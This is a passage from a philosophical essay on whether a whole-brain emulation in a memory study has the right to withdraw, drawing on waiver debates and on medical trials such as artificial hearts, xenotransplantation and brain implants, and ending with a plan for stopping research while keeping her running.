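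Circe had warned Ulysses about the Sirens, but no one had given Mara's donor a comparable warning. Mara's judgement is as good as it was on the day of the scan, and the investigator, rather than Mara, benefits if she stays. A Ulysses contract might suit an emulation in narrower circumstances. For example, if engineers warned her that a repair could cause several hours of panic, she might sensibly ask them to ignore any request to end her until the panic had passed.

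Rothblatt also offered an answer that doesn't depend on identity. Nobody can consent to being born, so somebody else has to consent on the newborn's behalf, and she thought an ethics committee, or a guardian such as an attorney, could do the same for a mindclone. Whoever consents must act in the new mind's interests and not mainly for the experiment's success. Developers would build the mind's reasoning, feelings and memories separately and seek approval before connecting them. They would first ask to connect a small part of each briefly, then request longer trials if the early ones caused no pain or fear. If instruments showed a serious problem, staff would put the mind into a sleep mode. At the end of an experiment, they would either manage the subject "gracefully" or continue its virtual life. Rothblatt expected the first mindclones to arise with little of this protection, because regulators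 would think they were mere code.

Rothblatt's own project, the Terasem Mind Uploading Experiment, collects people's digital records over decades and has psychologists compare each person with software that draws on the records. In her 2012 paper on the experiment, she wrote that it needed improvements, including closer attention to informed consent in case the software became conscious.

Proxy consent makes sense for the first moments of an emulation's life, when somebody has to decide and the emulation can't. Parents lose this authority over many years, as their child becomes able to decide for herself. Mara was a competent adult from the start, so a committee could speak for her only until somebody asked her, and the laboratory should have done that on the first day, before any tests. Proxy consent is harder to justify in Rothblatt's staged trials, because a mind that exists for a minute,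 so that researchers can find out whether it suffers, has no time to understand its position, let alone leave.

### When one copy leaves and another stays

Suppose the laboratory starts another copy from Mara's saved state to teach the two of them different material and compare what they forget. The new copy calls herself Ines. A month later, Ines wants to stop and Mara doesn't.

Some philosophical views make copies count for less than separate people. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, imagined running the same emulated life many times, with every run identical down to the surroundings and random numbers. He asked whether the repetitions would add anything of value. One answer, which he called replication futility, is that they add nothing, because the universe already contains that life. A weaker answer, replication inferiority, is that many runs of one life are worth less than the same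 number of different lives. Kent found the weaker intuition hard to escape, and argued that whichever answer holds for identical lives should very nearly hold for lives with tiny differences. Bostrom and Shulman, by contrast, proposed that two runs of a program produce twice as much conscious experience as one.

This disagreement doesn't affect Ines. Kent asked how much good there is in creating a life again, not what we owe someone who is already running. His argument also applies only to lives that are the same or almost the same. If Mara and Ines were identical and had identical surroundings, they would both refuse at the same moment and in the same words. Since one wants to leave and the other doesn't, they have already diverged in a way that matters.

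McKenzie and colleagues describe a related split among people who favour emulation. Some believe each branch immediately becomes a distinct person, so terminating it would be a death. Others locate identity mainly in memories and think creating and deleting branches could be permissible in some contexts, as long as the memories persist. The survey did not cover this question, so we don't know how common either belief is. But even someone who thinks Ines would survive in Mara has no reason to let researchers test Ines after she has refused. Ines would undergo the tests herself, and Mara's willingness would not make them less unpleasant for Ines.

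Each running copy should therefore hold her own right to withdraw. Ines can leave the study without Mara's permission, but she can't withdraw Mara. Ines and Mara share every memory from before they split, so researchers who keep recording Mara will keep learning about Ines. Identical twins face a similar problem in genetic research, where one twin's sample reveals most of the other's genome. It would be unreasonable to let Ines veto Mara's participation for this reason, but she can fairly ask the researchers not to use what they learn from Mara to draw conclusions about her.

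The saved state from which Ines started is a harder case because the two women have equal claims to it. Bostrom and Shulman's idea of shared rights is useful here. If either woman could authorise new copies alone, the laboratory would need to persuade only the more agreeable one. Requiring both to agree protects whichever of them has withdrawn.

The same rule should apply when there is only one copy. If Mara withdraws on Tuesday, someone restarted from Monday's saved state might willingly take Tuesday's test. The laboratory would then be running new procedures on a new person to get round a refusal, even though it could call this ordinary use of material it already holds. That person would also have most of Mara's reasons for leaving, and might well decide to leave by Wednesday. A withdrawal should stop the researchers from starting any earlier saved state for the study. Whether they must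 also delete those states is a separate question.

### Whether Mara could give up the right

If the right is Mara's own, she might be able to sign it away. Chwang, in *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research*, argued that participants sometimes can. He imagined researchers testing whether a new drug, already known to be safe, raises the oxygen saturation of the blood. Participants take the drug and wear a clip on one finger for five minutes. The drug is so expensive that the study will go ahead only if every participant guarantees to keep the clip on. Chwang thought that researchers and participants could rightly make that agreement. His argument was only about morality, and he left open whether the law should recognise such waivers, which might be too costly to check or too easy to abuse.

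Chwang's central argument concerns second-order autonomy, the freedom to decide which of one's own freedoms to keep. Someone with a right to sleep in on Saturdays can give it up by volunteering at a soup kitchen. If we protect the right to withdraw out of respect for people's autonomy, Chwang argued, we can't consistently forbid them to waive it. He also denied that enforcing a waiver is wrongful coercion. It looks that way only if we ignore the participant's earlier agreement, and by that reasoning a landlord who holds a tenant to a lease would be coercing her too. A ban on waivers also doesn't always serve participants' interests. Without waivers the oxygen study would not happen, and people who would have gained from it would not. Because a waiver can't be taken back, Chwang asked for stronger evidence that the participant really wants it.

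He seems right about the finger clip, and the same reasoning could cover some of Mara's tests. If a recording lasts ten minutes and stopping halfway would ruin a month's work, she could reasonably agree that morning to waive her right to stop it early. Her donor could not have waived that right for her if the donor was a different person, because second-order autonomy is a person's power over her own rights.

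A waiver for the whole study, by contrast, may not be valid even if Mara signs it herself. Chwang considered John Stuart Mill's view that nobody may sell himself into slavery, because giving up all future freedom defeats the purpose of protecting freedom. Chwang replied that an ordinary waiver gives up only a small part of a person's freedom for a limited time. But he allowed that if a study lasted for participants' whole lives and severely restricted what they could do, the right to withdraw from it might be as inalienable as the right against slavery. He added that the more important objection would be that nobody should run such a study at all.

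Mara's study might well fit this exception. It lasts five years, but if her hosting ends with the study, those years are her whole life as an emulation. Whether the study also restricts her severely depends on how the laboratory treats her outside the tests. She might have friends, work and long free evenings, or she might spend every waking hour in a simulated testing room. If she had free evenings and guaranteed hosting afterwards, five years of tests would be closer to a demanding job, and Chwang's argument for waivers would again have some force.

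Chwang's reply to another objection also fails for emulations. The political theorist Russell Hardin, using an example from Mill, had argued that some rights should be inalienable because workers can protect them only together. If employers may offer a ten-hour day instead of a nine-hour one, workers who accept it for the extra hour's pay may all end up working ten hours for what they used to earn in nine. Chwang doubted that waivers would spread through research in this way. He argued that participants have more bargaining power than researchers, because they can usually live comfortably without joining a study, while researchers struggle to recruit. He noted exceptions for patients whose last hope of treatment is a trial and for people who take part in research as a full-time job. Mara resembles people in both groups. If laboratories were allowed to ask for waivers, an emulation with no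 other host could not refuse, and soon every laboratory would probably ask for one.

A milder proposal is to let people leave but penalize them for it. In 2005, Sarah Edwards defended conditions on leaving, on what Chwang described as Kantian grounds. She suggested that an unconditional right to leave might fail to respect participants' autonomy, because autonomy involves more than acting on a whim. Chwang observed that a penalty is often the easiest way to enforce a promise, since collecting a fine is simpler than forcing someone to turn up for a blood test.

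Mara's circumstances reverse that practical point. She runs on the clinic's machines, so she can't stay away, and the researchers could present their material and record her response whether or not she cooperated. Fining her would be harder, because she may own nothing, and the most valuable thing the laboratory can take from her is her hosting. Edwards's proposal is tolerable for an emulation only if the penalty can't include loss of hosting. She might lose a bonus for finishing, for example, provided that she has money and somewhere to run without it.

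Chwang complained that people often called the right inalienable but that nobody had yet defended the claim. The philosopher Terrance McConnell defended it in 2010 in *The Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research*. McConnell calls a right inalienable if its holder's consent is not enough to justify others in infringing it. On that definition, Mara could still promise to finish, and she might even behave badly by breaking her promise, but it would not entitle anyone to test her against her will.

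That rule is better for emulations, at least for anything longer than a single short test. It hinders research somewhat, as Chwang said it would. But if a laboratory wrongly enforces a waiver against an ordinary volunteer, it has to keep her in the building, where she can shout or telephone a lawyer. Mara can complain only through the means the laboratory gives her.

### Copies that never refuse

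A laboratory that could not obtain a waiver might look for an emulation who would never want to leave. The simplest method is to start copies from the same saved state and ask each one until one agrees. Suppose that each copy has a one in ten chance of agreeing to five more years of tests, perhaps because small differences in the conversation sway her. If the chances are independent, a laboratory that starts 22 copies has about a 90% chance of getting at least one yes. The laboratory has not deceived or altered the copy who agrees, but her agreement is very weak evidence of what someone like her wants, since 90% of such copies would refuse. The laboratory would also have to decide what to do with the copies who refused.

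Bostrom and Shulman raised this kind of worry about digital minds in general, including faithful emulations of human brains. They held that an AI capable of informed consent should not work without giving it. But they did not think consent was a reliable safeguard, even for minds as capable as a human adult. Someone might engineer the consent, or an unusually compliant individual might copy itself in a market that rewards compliance until its copies formed an enormous exploited underclass.

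A partial remedy is to ask only once. If the first copy started from a saved state refuses, the laboratory should treat that refusal as final and start no more copies from that state. It should also report how many copies it started and how many refused, as researchers are supposed to report all their trials, not only the successful ones. Neither measure deals with a laboratory that picks an exceptionally docile donor. Choosing such a donor doesn't seem wrong in itself, since agreeable people already volunteer for research and their consent counts. The danger is that one agreeable donor could supply every participant in every study.

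Editing an emulation so that she never refuses is worse. The laboratory clearly must not remove Mara's wish to leave after she has formed it, but a donor might ask before the scan for an emulation who would enjoy the tests and never tire of them. Bostrom and Shulman did not think it generally wrong to design an AI with particular motivations, and they listed benefits of being able to change a mind, such as breaking an unwanted habit or keeping a promise. They also noted that a person may misjudge such a change and then be unable to regret it, because the new motives make her want to keep them. They wanted to avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of having been created. An emulation edited to welcome tests that hurt her would be such a mind.

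One safeguard they suggested was to let an earlier saved state of the same mind observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. The unedited Mara would probably notice things about her altered self that no committee would. But somebody would have to run her to get her opinion. She would then be another person on the laboratory's machines, with her own right to leave and her own need for hosting, and she might approve the change because she feared what would happen to her if she objected.

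If researchers ever had an emulation who could not refuse, they should stop relying on her agreement, because she would agree to harmless and cruel tests alike. Her position would be closer to that of a participant who lacks the capacity to consent, and she would need an independent guardian with the power to take her out of the study. The guardian would have to judge by how the tests affected her rather than by her stated wishes.

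### Agreeing in advance to an end date

A laboratory worried about the cost of hosting might ask the donor to agree that the emulation will run for five years and then end. The offer has the same structure as Chwang's oxygen study. Without the guarantee, the laboratory will not create the emulation. The donor may think five years well worth having. Mara may have thought so too when she woke up and read the agreement.

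The difficulty comes if she reaches the date and wants to go on. Chwang was willing to let people make irreversible choices, and he thought Kant was mistaken that suicide is always wrong. But his defence of such choices requires good evidence that the person genuinely wants what she is choosing, and a signature from five years earlier is poor evidence when the laboratory can ask her directly. The laboratory also cannot rely on having given her five years she would otherwise not have had, because the same reasoning would let parents take back everything they had given a ten-year-old.

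An end date can still be useful. The donor learns from it how long the laboratory has promised to pay, and Mara gets time to look for another host. It could also record her own wish to stop after five years, which she might hold to. The laboratory would still have to ask her again on the day, in private and with another way of continuing actually available, and follow the answer she gave then.

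## Medical trials in which leaving could cost the participant's life

Other research participants have depended on a study's equipment for their lives, as Mara would. Surgeons have run trials in which a machine did the work of the participant's heart, and in a few other kinds of study, someone who leaves at the wrong moment may die or endanger other people. Accounts of these trials were not written with emulations in mind, but they show what doctors did when a participant was free to leave a study but might not survive leaving.

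### Artificial hearts

On December 2, 1982, surgeons at the University of Utah replaced Barney Clark's heart with a Jarvik-7, an artificial heart that ran on compressed air. Hoses connected his chest to a compressor weighing about 400 pounds. Clark, a retired dentist, had no other treatment available, and the selection rules excluded anyone who could have left the study safely. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the hospital's review panel had insisted that the first recipient be too old for a transplant or any alternative therapy.

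Clark was formally free to leave at any time, since American regulations already required researchers to tell participants so. His consent form explained poorly what leaving would involve. History News Network's *Hero or Victim?* reports that George Annas of Boston University called the form "incomplete, internally inconsistent, and confusing". The sociologist Renée Fox and the historian Judith Swazey found irregularities in how the university's review board had approved the operation, and judged the case "fundamentally unethical".

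Press reports in December 1982 said that Clark had a key he could use to switch off the compressor if his suffering became too great. The key existed, and the doctors may well have meant Clark to use it if he wished, but other people made the decision after he no longer could. In footage from March 1983 shown by Retro Report, Clark's surgeon, William DeVries, tells reporters that Clark's lungs failed, then his brain, and that "when the key was turned off, his heart failed". In University of Utah Health's *First Artificial Heart 30 Years Later* (2012), DeVries recalls that Clark was up reading the newspaper on day 112, and that an hour later he was unconscious and his blood pressure had dropped to zero. The doctors then agreed to turn off the pump, with his wife beside him.

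Clark's key would have let him leave the trial only by shutting off the compressor and dying. To leave and stay alive, he would have needed the doctors to stop their research but keep the compressor running, and the key couldn't make them do that. An emulation with a button that ends her existence would likewise need the researchers' cooperation to leave a study and keep running.

Paul Rolly reported for United Press International in February 1983 that the university's president had promised that Clark would not pay for the operation or the hospital stay, by then estimated at more than $135,000. Private donations and research funds were to cover the bill. As Rolly reported it, the promise did not depend on how long Clark cooperated. When the president made it, everyone also expected Clark to die fairly soon. According to Time, a later recipient, William Schroeder, lived for 620 days on a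 Jarvik-7, though he had serious strokes in the first three weeks and his quality of life was poor.

In 2001 surgeons began a trial of the AbioCor, an artificial heart that drew its power through the skin without hoses. The same year the ethicist Katrina Bramstedt published a consent form for artificial-heart trials. Hansson's review of the ethics of removing medical implants, *The ethics of explantation* (2021), cites it as a rare example that covers both removing the device and turning it off. Hansson thought that regulations granting every participant an unconditional right to withdraw were written without such trials in mind.

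Hansson treats artificial hearts as an exception to the right to withdraw. In his view, a participant who asks to leave such a trial and have the heart removed is in effect asking for their life to be ended. A doctor who agreed would gravely harm the patient and, in many countries, might be committing a crime. Hansson thinks respect for the patient's choice has to be weighed against the duty not to harm case by case, and that a removal that would predictably kill the patient is highly problematic even with consent.

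The worry about removing hearts is reasonable, but it doesn't justify limiting the right to leave a trial. Hansson's exception treats two requests as one. Someone with an artificial heart can ask the researchers to stop their tests without asking anyone to stop the heart, and a doctor who agrees to stop the tests harms no one. Only a request to stop the heart needs special rules. A hospital that accepted the exception as Hansson words it could keep a patient in a trial when he only wanted the blood tests to stop.

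Elsewhere in the same article, Hansson proposes that an implant which replaces a body part, or takes over much of its function, should count as a "supplemented body part". The patient would then have essentially the same right to it as to an original organ, even if surgeons implanted it for a trial. This right comes from what the device does for the person, so it doesn't matter who bought it, and it ends once the device stops working or a surgeon removes it. Hansson therefore disagrees with Bramstedt, who saw little ethical difference between stopping dialysis or a ventilator because treatment has become futile and stopping an artificial heart for the same reason.

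If function is what counts, Mara's computers have a better claim to the status of a body part than any pump, since they do the work of her entire brain. Hansson would probably disagree, because he was writing about objects inside a body and called it absurd to give a laptop or a smartphone that status. But Mara, unlike a laptop's owner, could not go on thinking if someone took her computers away. A more serious difficulty is that her machines fill a room that the laboratory owns and might want for another study, while an implanted heart occupies space that nobody else could use. Clark's compressor is a closer comparison, because it was outside his body and the hospital could have used it for someone else. Yet it is hard to imagine anyone in Utah taking it away because he had refused a test.

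### Transplants and deliberate infections

In a stem-cell transplant trial, the danger of leaving rises and falls within a few weeks. Doctors first give high-dose chemotherapy, sometimes with radiation, which destroys both diseased and healthy bone marrow. Some days later they infuse stem cells from a donor or cells collected earlier from the patient. A participant who leaves before the chemotherapy loses the chance of the treatment. One who leaves between the chemotherapy and the infusion has little marrow left to make blood cells, and without the transplant is likely to die of infection or bleeding. Once the new marrow works, leaving is much safer, though the participant still needs medical care.

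His right to withdraw is the same throughout. He is protected in the dangerous days because his doctors can cancel the experiment and still give him the cells. The infusion is his treatment, whatever the researchers hoped to learn from it. Where the transplant itself is standard care, the insurer or health service that pays for other transplants can pay for this one. It would be monstrous for a team that had just destroyed his marrow to withhold the cells because he had declined a research biopsy.

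Mara's laboratory is in a similar position. Its scan destroyed the only brain that could have supported her memories and character, and the laboratory supplied computers as the replacement. The comparison is imperfect because her donor may have been dying anyway, and because Mara needs the replacement for as long as she exists, whereas the patient is in danger only until new marrow grows.

Trials of xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into people, are unusual because some of those involved want participants never to leave, for fear that a pig virus might infect a recipient and spread. *Clinical Trials of Xenotransplantation and Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Spillman and Sade, 2025) describes the American requirements, which the FDA reaffirmed in 2016. Recipients must give specimens before and just after the operation, then at intervals of up to five years until they die.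 The specimens are stored for at least 50 years, and the recipient's family and close contacts must also be monitored.

Spillman and Sade argue that lifelong surveillance in effect abolishes the right to withdraw. They write that nobody has officially addressed this conflict or worked out how to enforce the surveillance without draconian quarantine laws. They think a Ulysses contract might be a reasonable model for the monitoring. They also believe that candidates should count as vulnerable because they are desperate. Most are dying and cannot have a human organ, and the results so far offer them only modest hope. When Spillman and Sade wrote, one recipient of a gene-edited pig heart had lived for seven weeks, and the latest kidney from a similar pig had worked for eight.

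Spillman and Sade describe three options that researchers could offer a candidate for a pig organ transplant: accept lifelong monitoring, refuse it and stay out of the trial, or join on the understanding that surgeons will remove the organ if he withdraws. A patient who lost a pig kidney would usually go back to dialysis, but one who lost a pig heart would die. Spillman and Sade leave open whether offering these choices is coercive or a reasonable necessity for public safety.

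The offer to join on those terms is the closest medicine has come to telling Mara she must stay or be switched off, and the public-health argument for it is weak. Spillman and Sade themselves note that taking the organ out might reduce the risk of a later infection but would not eliminate it. The threat of removal would therefore do more to keep people in the trial than to stop viruses from spreading. If the risk justifies compulsory tests, a public-health law could require them of everyone who has received an animal organ, whether or not they are still in a study, without requiring the organ's removal.

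Researchers still disagreed about the right to withdraw when formal trials of pig-kidney transplants were due to begin. Spillman and Sade reported in April 2025 that the FDA had cleared two companies to start studies that year. That June, The Hastings Center (2025), a bioethics institute, issued recommendations for such trials and recorded a disagreement over whether participants should have to accept long-term or lifelong monitoring. Padilla, an epidemiologist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, argues in *Informed consent is central ethical issue for studies of pig organ transplants* that consent forms should state that subjects cannot withdraw. SACX, a committee that advised the American government on xenotransplantation, had earlier attempted a compromise in its report on consent, which includes the heading "Voluntary Enrollment Accompanied by an Agreement to Follow Responsibilities".

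*Xenograft recipients and the right to withdraw from a clinical trial*, however, reviews the case for waiving that right and concludes that, given the ethical and legal obstacles, trials that need a waiver may not be justifiable at all. That may be too strict, because giving an occasional blood sample is a small burden and protects people who never agreed to any risk. But none of this helps Mara's laboratory. She is not infectious, and if she refuses her memory tests, only the researchers and those who might have used their results would be worse off.

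Infection challenge studies put other people at risk more directly. Researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers, for instance with malaria or cholera, usually to test a vaccine or a drug. For *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries*, Jamrozik and Selgelid (2020) reviewed the ethics literature and interviewed 45 scientists and ethicists. More than 40,000 people had joined such studies since the Second World War, and Jamrozik and Selgelid knew of no reported deaths in the recent ones. This safety record depends on careful selection and prompt treatment, and the illnesses can still be severe. In North American cholera studies, some volunteers lost over 13 litres of fluid through diarrhoea. A volunteer in that state who left without treatment could die.

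Jamrozik and Selgelid don't dispute that volunteers may withdraw, but they point out that those who withdraw or disappear after being infected may harm themselves or infect others. Researchers have tried to address this in their protocols, sometimes with help from public-health authorities, but Jamrozik and Selgelid call the problem unresolved. They say researchers have a heavy duty to keep the danger small, whether or not volunteers have a duty to accept treatment or isolation.

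Money is a lesser problem here because the illness is short. Studies treat their volunteers and often pay them. One residential study in Kenya paid up to about $500, roughly in line with local wages, while studies in Colombia only reimbursed expenses. Letting a volunteer refuse further research samples and still take the antibiotics also eases much of the difficulty. If he is contagious, the authorities may have grounds to isolate him, as they would anyone else with the disease, whether or not he signed a consent form.

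### Brain implants and the cost of leaving

Brain implants seldom keep anyone alive, but they raise the question of what happens to the device when the participant is well and the study is over, which hardly came up for Clark. Hansson gives participants the right to leave at any time and have the implant removed, and gives those who benefit from it the right to keep it after the trial, free of charge.

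Honoring both rights costs money. Hansson discusses a 2019 article in which Sierra-Mercado and colleagues accepted that participants arguably have a right to refuse to keep a device in their bodies, but concluded that researchers should not have to pay for its removal if this would be incompatible with "the sustainability of the research enterprise". Hansson called this argument remarkable because it makes participants' basic rights secondary to the project's finances. He concluded that a team should not run a trial if it cannot afford to let people leave.

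Sierra-Mercado and colleagues have a point that the expense of withdrawal will prevent some useful studies. Hansson's answer is still better, because researchers know the price before they begin and participants do not control it. If a team does not budget for removal, the right to withdraw will fail when a participant tries to use it. Removing an implant has a limited cost because a surgeon does it once. Keeping an implant working can require funding for decades, and an emulation would need the same kind of continuing funding.

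Research sponsors have a poor record of paying such bills. Hansson describes a trial of deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes deliver current to the brain, for depression that had resisted other treatment. Some participants improved and wanted to keep the implant. The project would pay only to remove it or to fit a rechargeable battery, so they had to pay for the rest themselves or find a donor. According to the article that Hansson cites, most sponsors of brain-implant trials cover neither. Participants in the Dobelle project, which ran from about 1975 to 2005, fared worse. They were blind people who had paid up to $200,000 each to take part. Electrodes on their visual cortex turned camera images into patterns of light. Some could use the device to find their way about or detect objects, and they felt a profound loss when it failed or the study ended.

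Hansson thinks that trials planned in this way break existing guidance. The Declaration of Helsinki requires arrangements for participants who still need a treatment that the trial has shown to help them. He also quotes the physician and ethicist Joseph Fins, who holds that investigators who implant a device owe the participant continuing care and must pay for it. Both rules concern treatments for a condition. But if implanting an electrode to relieve depression creates a duty of continuing care, it would be odd if running a machine on which someone's whole mental life depends did not.

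People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed. A brain-computer interface, which turns recorded brain signals into commands for a computer, may let them spell out words. Klein, Peters and Higger argued in 2018 that the usual rules for stopping randomised trials are poorly suited to deciding when to end an exploratory study of such a device. Ending the study may take away the participant's best means of saying that he objects. Withdrawal can also be risky for him, because if he spells out that he is tired of the experiments, he may lose the speller as a result. Anyone responsible for such a study ought to find out what he wants done with the device while he can still use it to answer.

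### Separating withdrawal from removal

Most of these cases suggest that a participant can leave a study without giving up the treatment it provided. Zhao and Lin (2026) make this point most clearly in *Consent in flux*, written three months after China approved an implanted brain-computer interface for routine clinical use. They criticise the assumption that a participant must either stay in the study or return to her earlier condition, since she could also leave and keep the implant, with continuing support. They want consent forms to state plainly that withdrawing does not automatically mean removal, and they want doctors and participants to decide about removal separately.

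Zhao and Lin begin with consent forms that say the researchers will remove the device when the study ends. A participant may sign such a form freely, but they ask whether her signature still justifies removal after she has lived with the device for years. She could not know what that would be like when she signed, and by the end she may rely on the device and experience it as part of herself. One user of a robotic arm said that on about the second day of training she stopped saying she moved the robotic arm and started saying she moved her own arm. A woman known as Patient R had an implant that warned her of epileptic seizures. After surgeons removed it against her wishes, she described losing a part of herself that nothing could replace.

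Zhao and Lin accept that illness, childbirth and many other experiences also change people in ways they could not foresee, and that this alone does not cancel earlier agreements. They limit their claim to devices that connect directly to the brain, that the person has come to depend on, and that she feels are part of how she acts. In such cases, they argue, her original consent to the implant and the research still stands but no longer settles whether anyone may remove the device. If she is competent and has changed her mind, her present wishes should carry substantial weight, much as a competent patient's wishes override an advance directive she wrote earlier. Zhao and Lin don't estimate how many users come to feel this way about a device, and one of the interview studies they rely on had only nine participants.

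Under one proposal, an ethics panel would decide whether to remove a participant's device by asking whether she depends on it or identifies with it, whether keeping it is safe, and what she now wants. The panel would then ask whether anyone can realistically support the device, including its batteries, software updates and medical monitoring, and who is responsible for each. If she wants the device and keeping it is safe and feasible, she would keep it. If keeping it is unsafe or infeasible, it would be removed and she would receive psychological support.

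The question about support makes money a factor again. Hansson says that no one should lose a working implant for economic reasons, while Zhao and Lin would allow removal when nobody can provide upkeep. Their position is understandable for a brain-computer interface, since an unsupported device can fail inside someone's head, and a person who loses it survives, however badly she feels the loss. It is much less acceptable for equipment that keeps someone alive, because a panel would then be approving a death because nobody had budgeted for support. Researchers need to settle who will support such equipment before the study begins, as Hansson's rule about finances requires.

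Zhao and Lin also note that the Chinese province of Hubei has set a reimbursable fee of 3,139 yuan for removing an implanted interface, but there is no matching provision for keeping one. They worry that this may subtly pressure participants to agree to removal. They also cite an interview study with 23 researchers and 21 participants in implant trials, which found no clear standard for whether people should keep their devices after a trial.

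Part of the answer may come from moral entanglement, a term Zhao and Lin attribute to Goering and colleagues. A team that implants a device, trains someone to use it and watches her build her life around it acquires responsibilities that the protocol did not list. Zhao and Lin add that this doesn't oblige researchers to support a device indefinitely. But it does mean that they cannot treat the participant's dependence as her misfortune alone, since they helped cause it.

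Leaving the research is easier to separate from ending treatment in some of these trials than in others. It is easiest for the stem-cell patient, who can leave the research and still receive his cells, and for the infected volunteer, who can leave and still take his antibiotics. Separation is also possible in principle for artificial hearts, although the surviving accounts of Clark describe no arrangement for him to leave the research and keep the pump. It is hardest in the animal-organ trials, because some of the monitoring protects other people and might have to continue after the research stops. Even in those trials, no good reason has emerged for making the organ itself depend on staying in the study. Whoever keeps a participant alive can therefore accept her refusal of research at once and treat stopping the equipment as a new decision that needs its own reasons and her consent.

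### Where emulations differ from patients

A heart patient who leaves a study can still receive care as a patient. Hospitals have wards, staff and established ways of paying for the treatment of failing hearts, and if one team can no longer care for him, another may be able to. This was less true for Clark than for later patients, because in 1982 few people knew how to look after a man with a Jarvik-7, though other hospitals learned over time. No institution yet exists to take over an emulation, so a laboratory could accept Mara's withdrawal and agree that her hosting was a separate matter, but have nobody to discuss it with.

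A patient's lifespan also limits the cost of care. The first artificial hearts went to people who were close to death, and even Schroeder lived only 620 days with his. A healthy emulation on well-maintained machines might run indefinitely. When the University of Utah promised that Clark would pay nothing, it took on a large bill of uncertain size, but nobody thought it might still be paying a century later. Fins's principle that investigators must meet the costs of continuing care is reasonable over a human lifespan, but much harder to accept when the care might never end.

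The remaining difference may work in Mara's favour. Doctors cannot stop a patient with an artificial heart and restart him when funding arrives, so turning off the machine is final. A patient whose implant does not keep him alive from minute to minute has more chance to change his mind. Hansson describes a patient who insisted that doctors remove his implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart out of a dangerous rhythm, although they told him that it had already saved his life twice. Four months later his heart stopped. A bystander helped him, an intensive care unit saved him, and he demanded and got a new defibrillator.

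He was lucky to live long enough to change his mind. With a saved state, Mara would not need that luck, provided that someone kept the record safe and was willing to run it. The laboratory could also make a second copy before stopping her, and might then claim that it had not ended anyone's existence. Medicine offers little guidance on either possibility, because no heart surgeon has had to decide whether a patient who is stopped but could be restarted tomorrow or in fifty years has been allowed to leave.

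## Leaving the study and continuing to run

If Mara wants to leave the study and go on living, the laboratory can stop testing her and keep her running. Doctors can already separate research from life support for most patients who depend on a trial's equipment. This separation is harder in software. A heart pump and a research biopsy are physically separate, but the same code may both compute Mara's next thought and log it for the study.

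### What her life needs

Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, an article about a talk by Anders Sandberg, lists rights for emulations that its writer first proposed in 2010. These include a right not to be shut down and a right not to be experimented on, but the list doesn't include a way to tell which parts of a laboratory's system serve which right. A reasonable test is whether an emulation who had never joined a study would also need the part.

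| Part of the system | What Mara's life needs | What only the study needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Enough processors and memory to run her at a usable speed | Extra capacity for recording and analysis |
| Simulation software | The program that updates her neurons and connections | Tools that stimulate chosen neurons or log their activity |
| Body and surroundings | A body she can control, somewhere to live, things to do | The testing room and the material for the tests |
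| Links to other people | Calls, messages, visitors, news, a lawyer | Scheduled interviews with researchers |
| Backups | Recent saved states in more than one place | States from before and after each test |
| Security | Protection against intruders and curious staff | Protection of unpublished results |
| Repair | Replacing failed parts and correcting faults | Changes that make her easier to record |

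Some items could easily be put in the wrong column. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing needed for two kinds of simplified human brain model. Both left out long-term changes in the connections between neurons, so neither could form new memories. Mara's laboratory must have included these changes, because it was studying memory. An administrator looking for savings might classify them as part of the study and switch them off when she left. Mara would then be unable to remember last week's visitors, like a patient with severe amnesia.

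The laboratory could also economise on Mara's body. Some people think an emulation needs a detailed copy of the original body, because brains work badly when they lose sensory or motor contact with the world, and motor skills depend on the size and weight of a person's own limbs. Others reply, as Zanichelli and colleagues report, that people who lose limbs or have a cochlea replaced remain who they are. Both sides could be right about Mara, who might still be herself with a cruder body but no longer able to play the piano. If the laboratory downgraded her body because she had withdrawn, it would be penalising her.

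### The handover

No code or regulation describes how a laboratory should hand over an emulation who has withdrawn. A careful laboratory would begin by stopping the research procedures, including any that Mara doesn't know about. For example, a memory researcher might have hung a picture in her hallway to test months later whether she remembered it without trying to. The researchers should tell her about any such procedures and let her decide whether the picture stays.

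Engineers would then switch off the research recording. The machines will still hold her brain activity because they need it to run the simulation, but only backups and a short list of alarms should copy it out. A promise from the researchers not to look is not enough. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) points out that an outsider could access an emulation's memories and experiences comparatively easily, since the activity of its whole brain is available to decode. The engineers should cancel the researchers' access, and someone independent should check that they have.

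The alarms have to be ready before the recording stops, or nobody will notice if something goes wrong that evening. Most of them need no access to Mara's mind, because a technician can tell from temperatures, power readings and failed memory chips that a machine is in trouble without learning what she is thinking. A few dangers show up only in her simulated brain. For example, Linssen and Koene warn that if a simulation's time steps are too large, its neurons can start firing together when they shouldn't. Software could check for this inside the simulation and send out a warning without the brain activity that triggered it. The laboratory should write down what each alarm measures, who receives it and when they delete it, and Mara should approve the list. She can't reasonably object to a thermometer in the server room, but she may refuse the alarms that read her brain activity, as a competent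 patient may refuse a heart monitor.

The researchers may keep her test results, but Mara would take control of all her saved states, including those the researchers made for the study. She and Ines would have to decide together about the one they share. If the laboratory encrypts the files, it can keep storing them without being able to open them. But Mara can't enter a password when she isn't running, so nobody could restart her after a crash. One solution is to give her a complete key and split a second one between the laboratory and a trustee she chooses, so that they can restart her together but neither can start a copy alone.

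Mara also needs to decide how often to make new backups. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg imagines an emulation who is destroyed and then restored "minus the memories since last backup". If Mara's host made backups every Sunday, a fire on Saturday would erase six days of her memories.

Someone independent should confirm that all this has happened. The panel that Zhao and Lin propose for decisions about brain implants would include a neurologist or neurosurgeon, a psychologist or psychiatrist, an engineer who knows the device, and a member from outside the research team. Mara's panel would mostly check that the recording is off and that the right people hold the keys, so the engineer would be its most useful member.

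### Moving to other machines

Mara can then stay on the same machines or move. Staying is safer at first, because the way she runs doesn't have to change. But she may not want to live among people she has just disappointed, and the laboratory may want its computers back.

A saved state is a very long list of numbers that is useless without a program to interpret it. Zanichelli and colleagues name eight software packages for simulating neurons and say there are many more. The laboratory that made the first human emulation would probably have written its own, and might regard the code as a trade secret. Linssen and Koene think an emulation could generally move between hosts with comparable models. But an emulation whose model was built around unusual hardware, such as chips whose circuits imitate neurons, could face what they call "operator lock-in".

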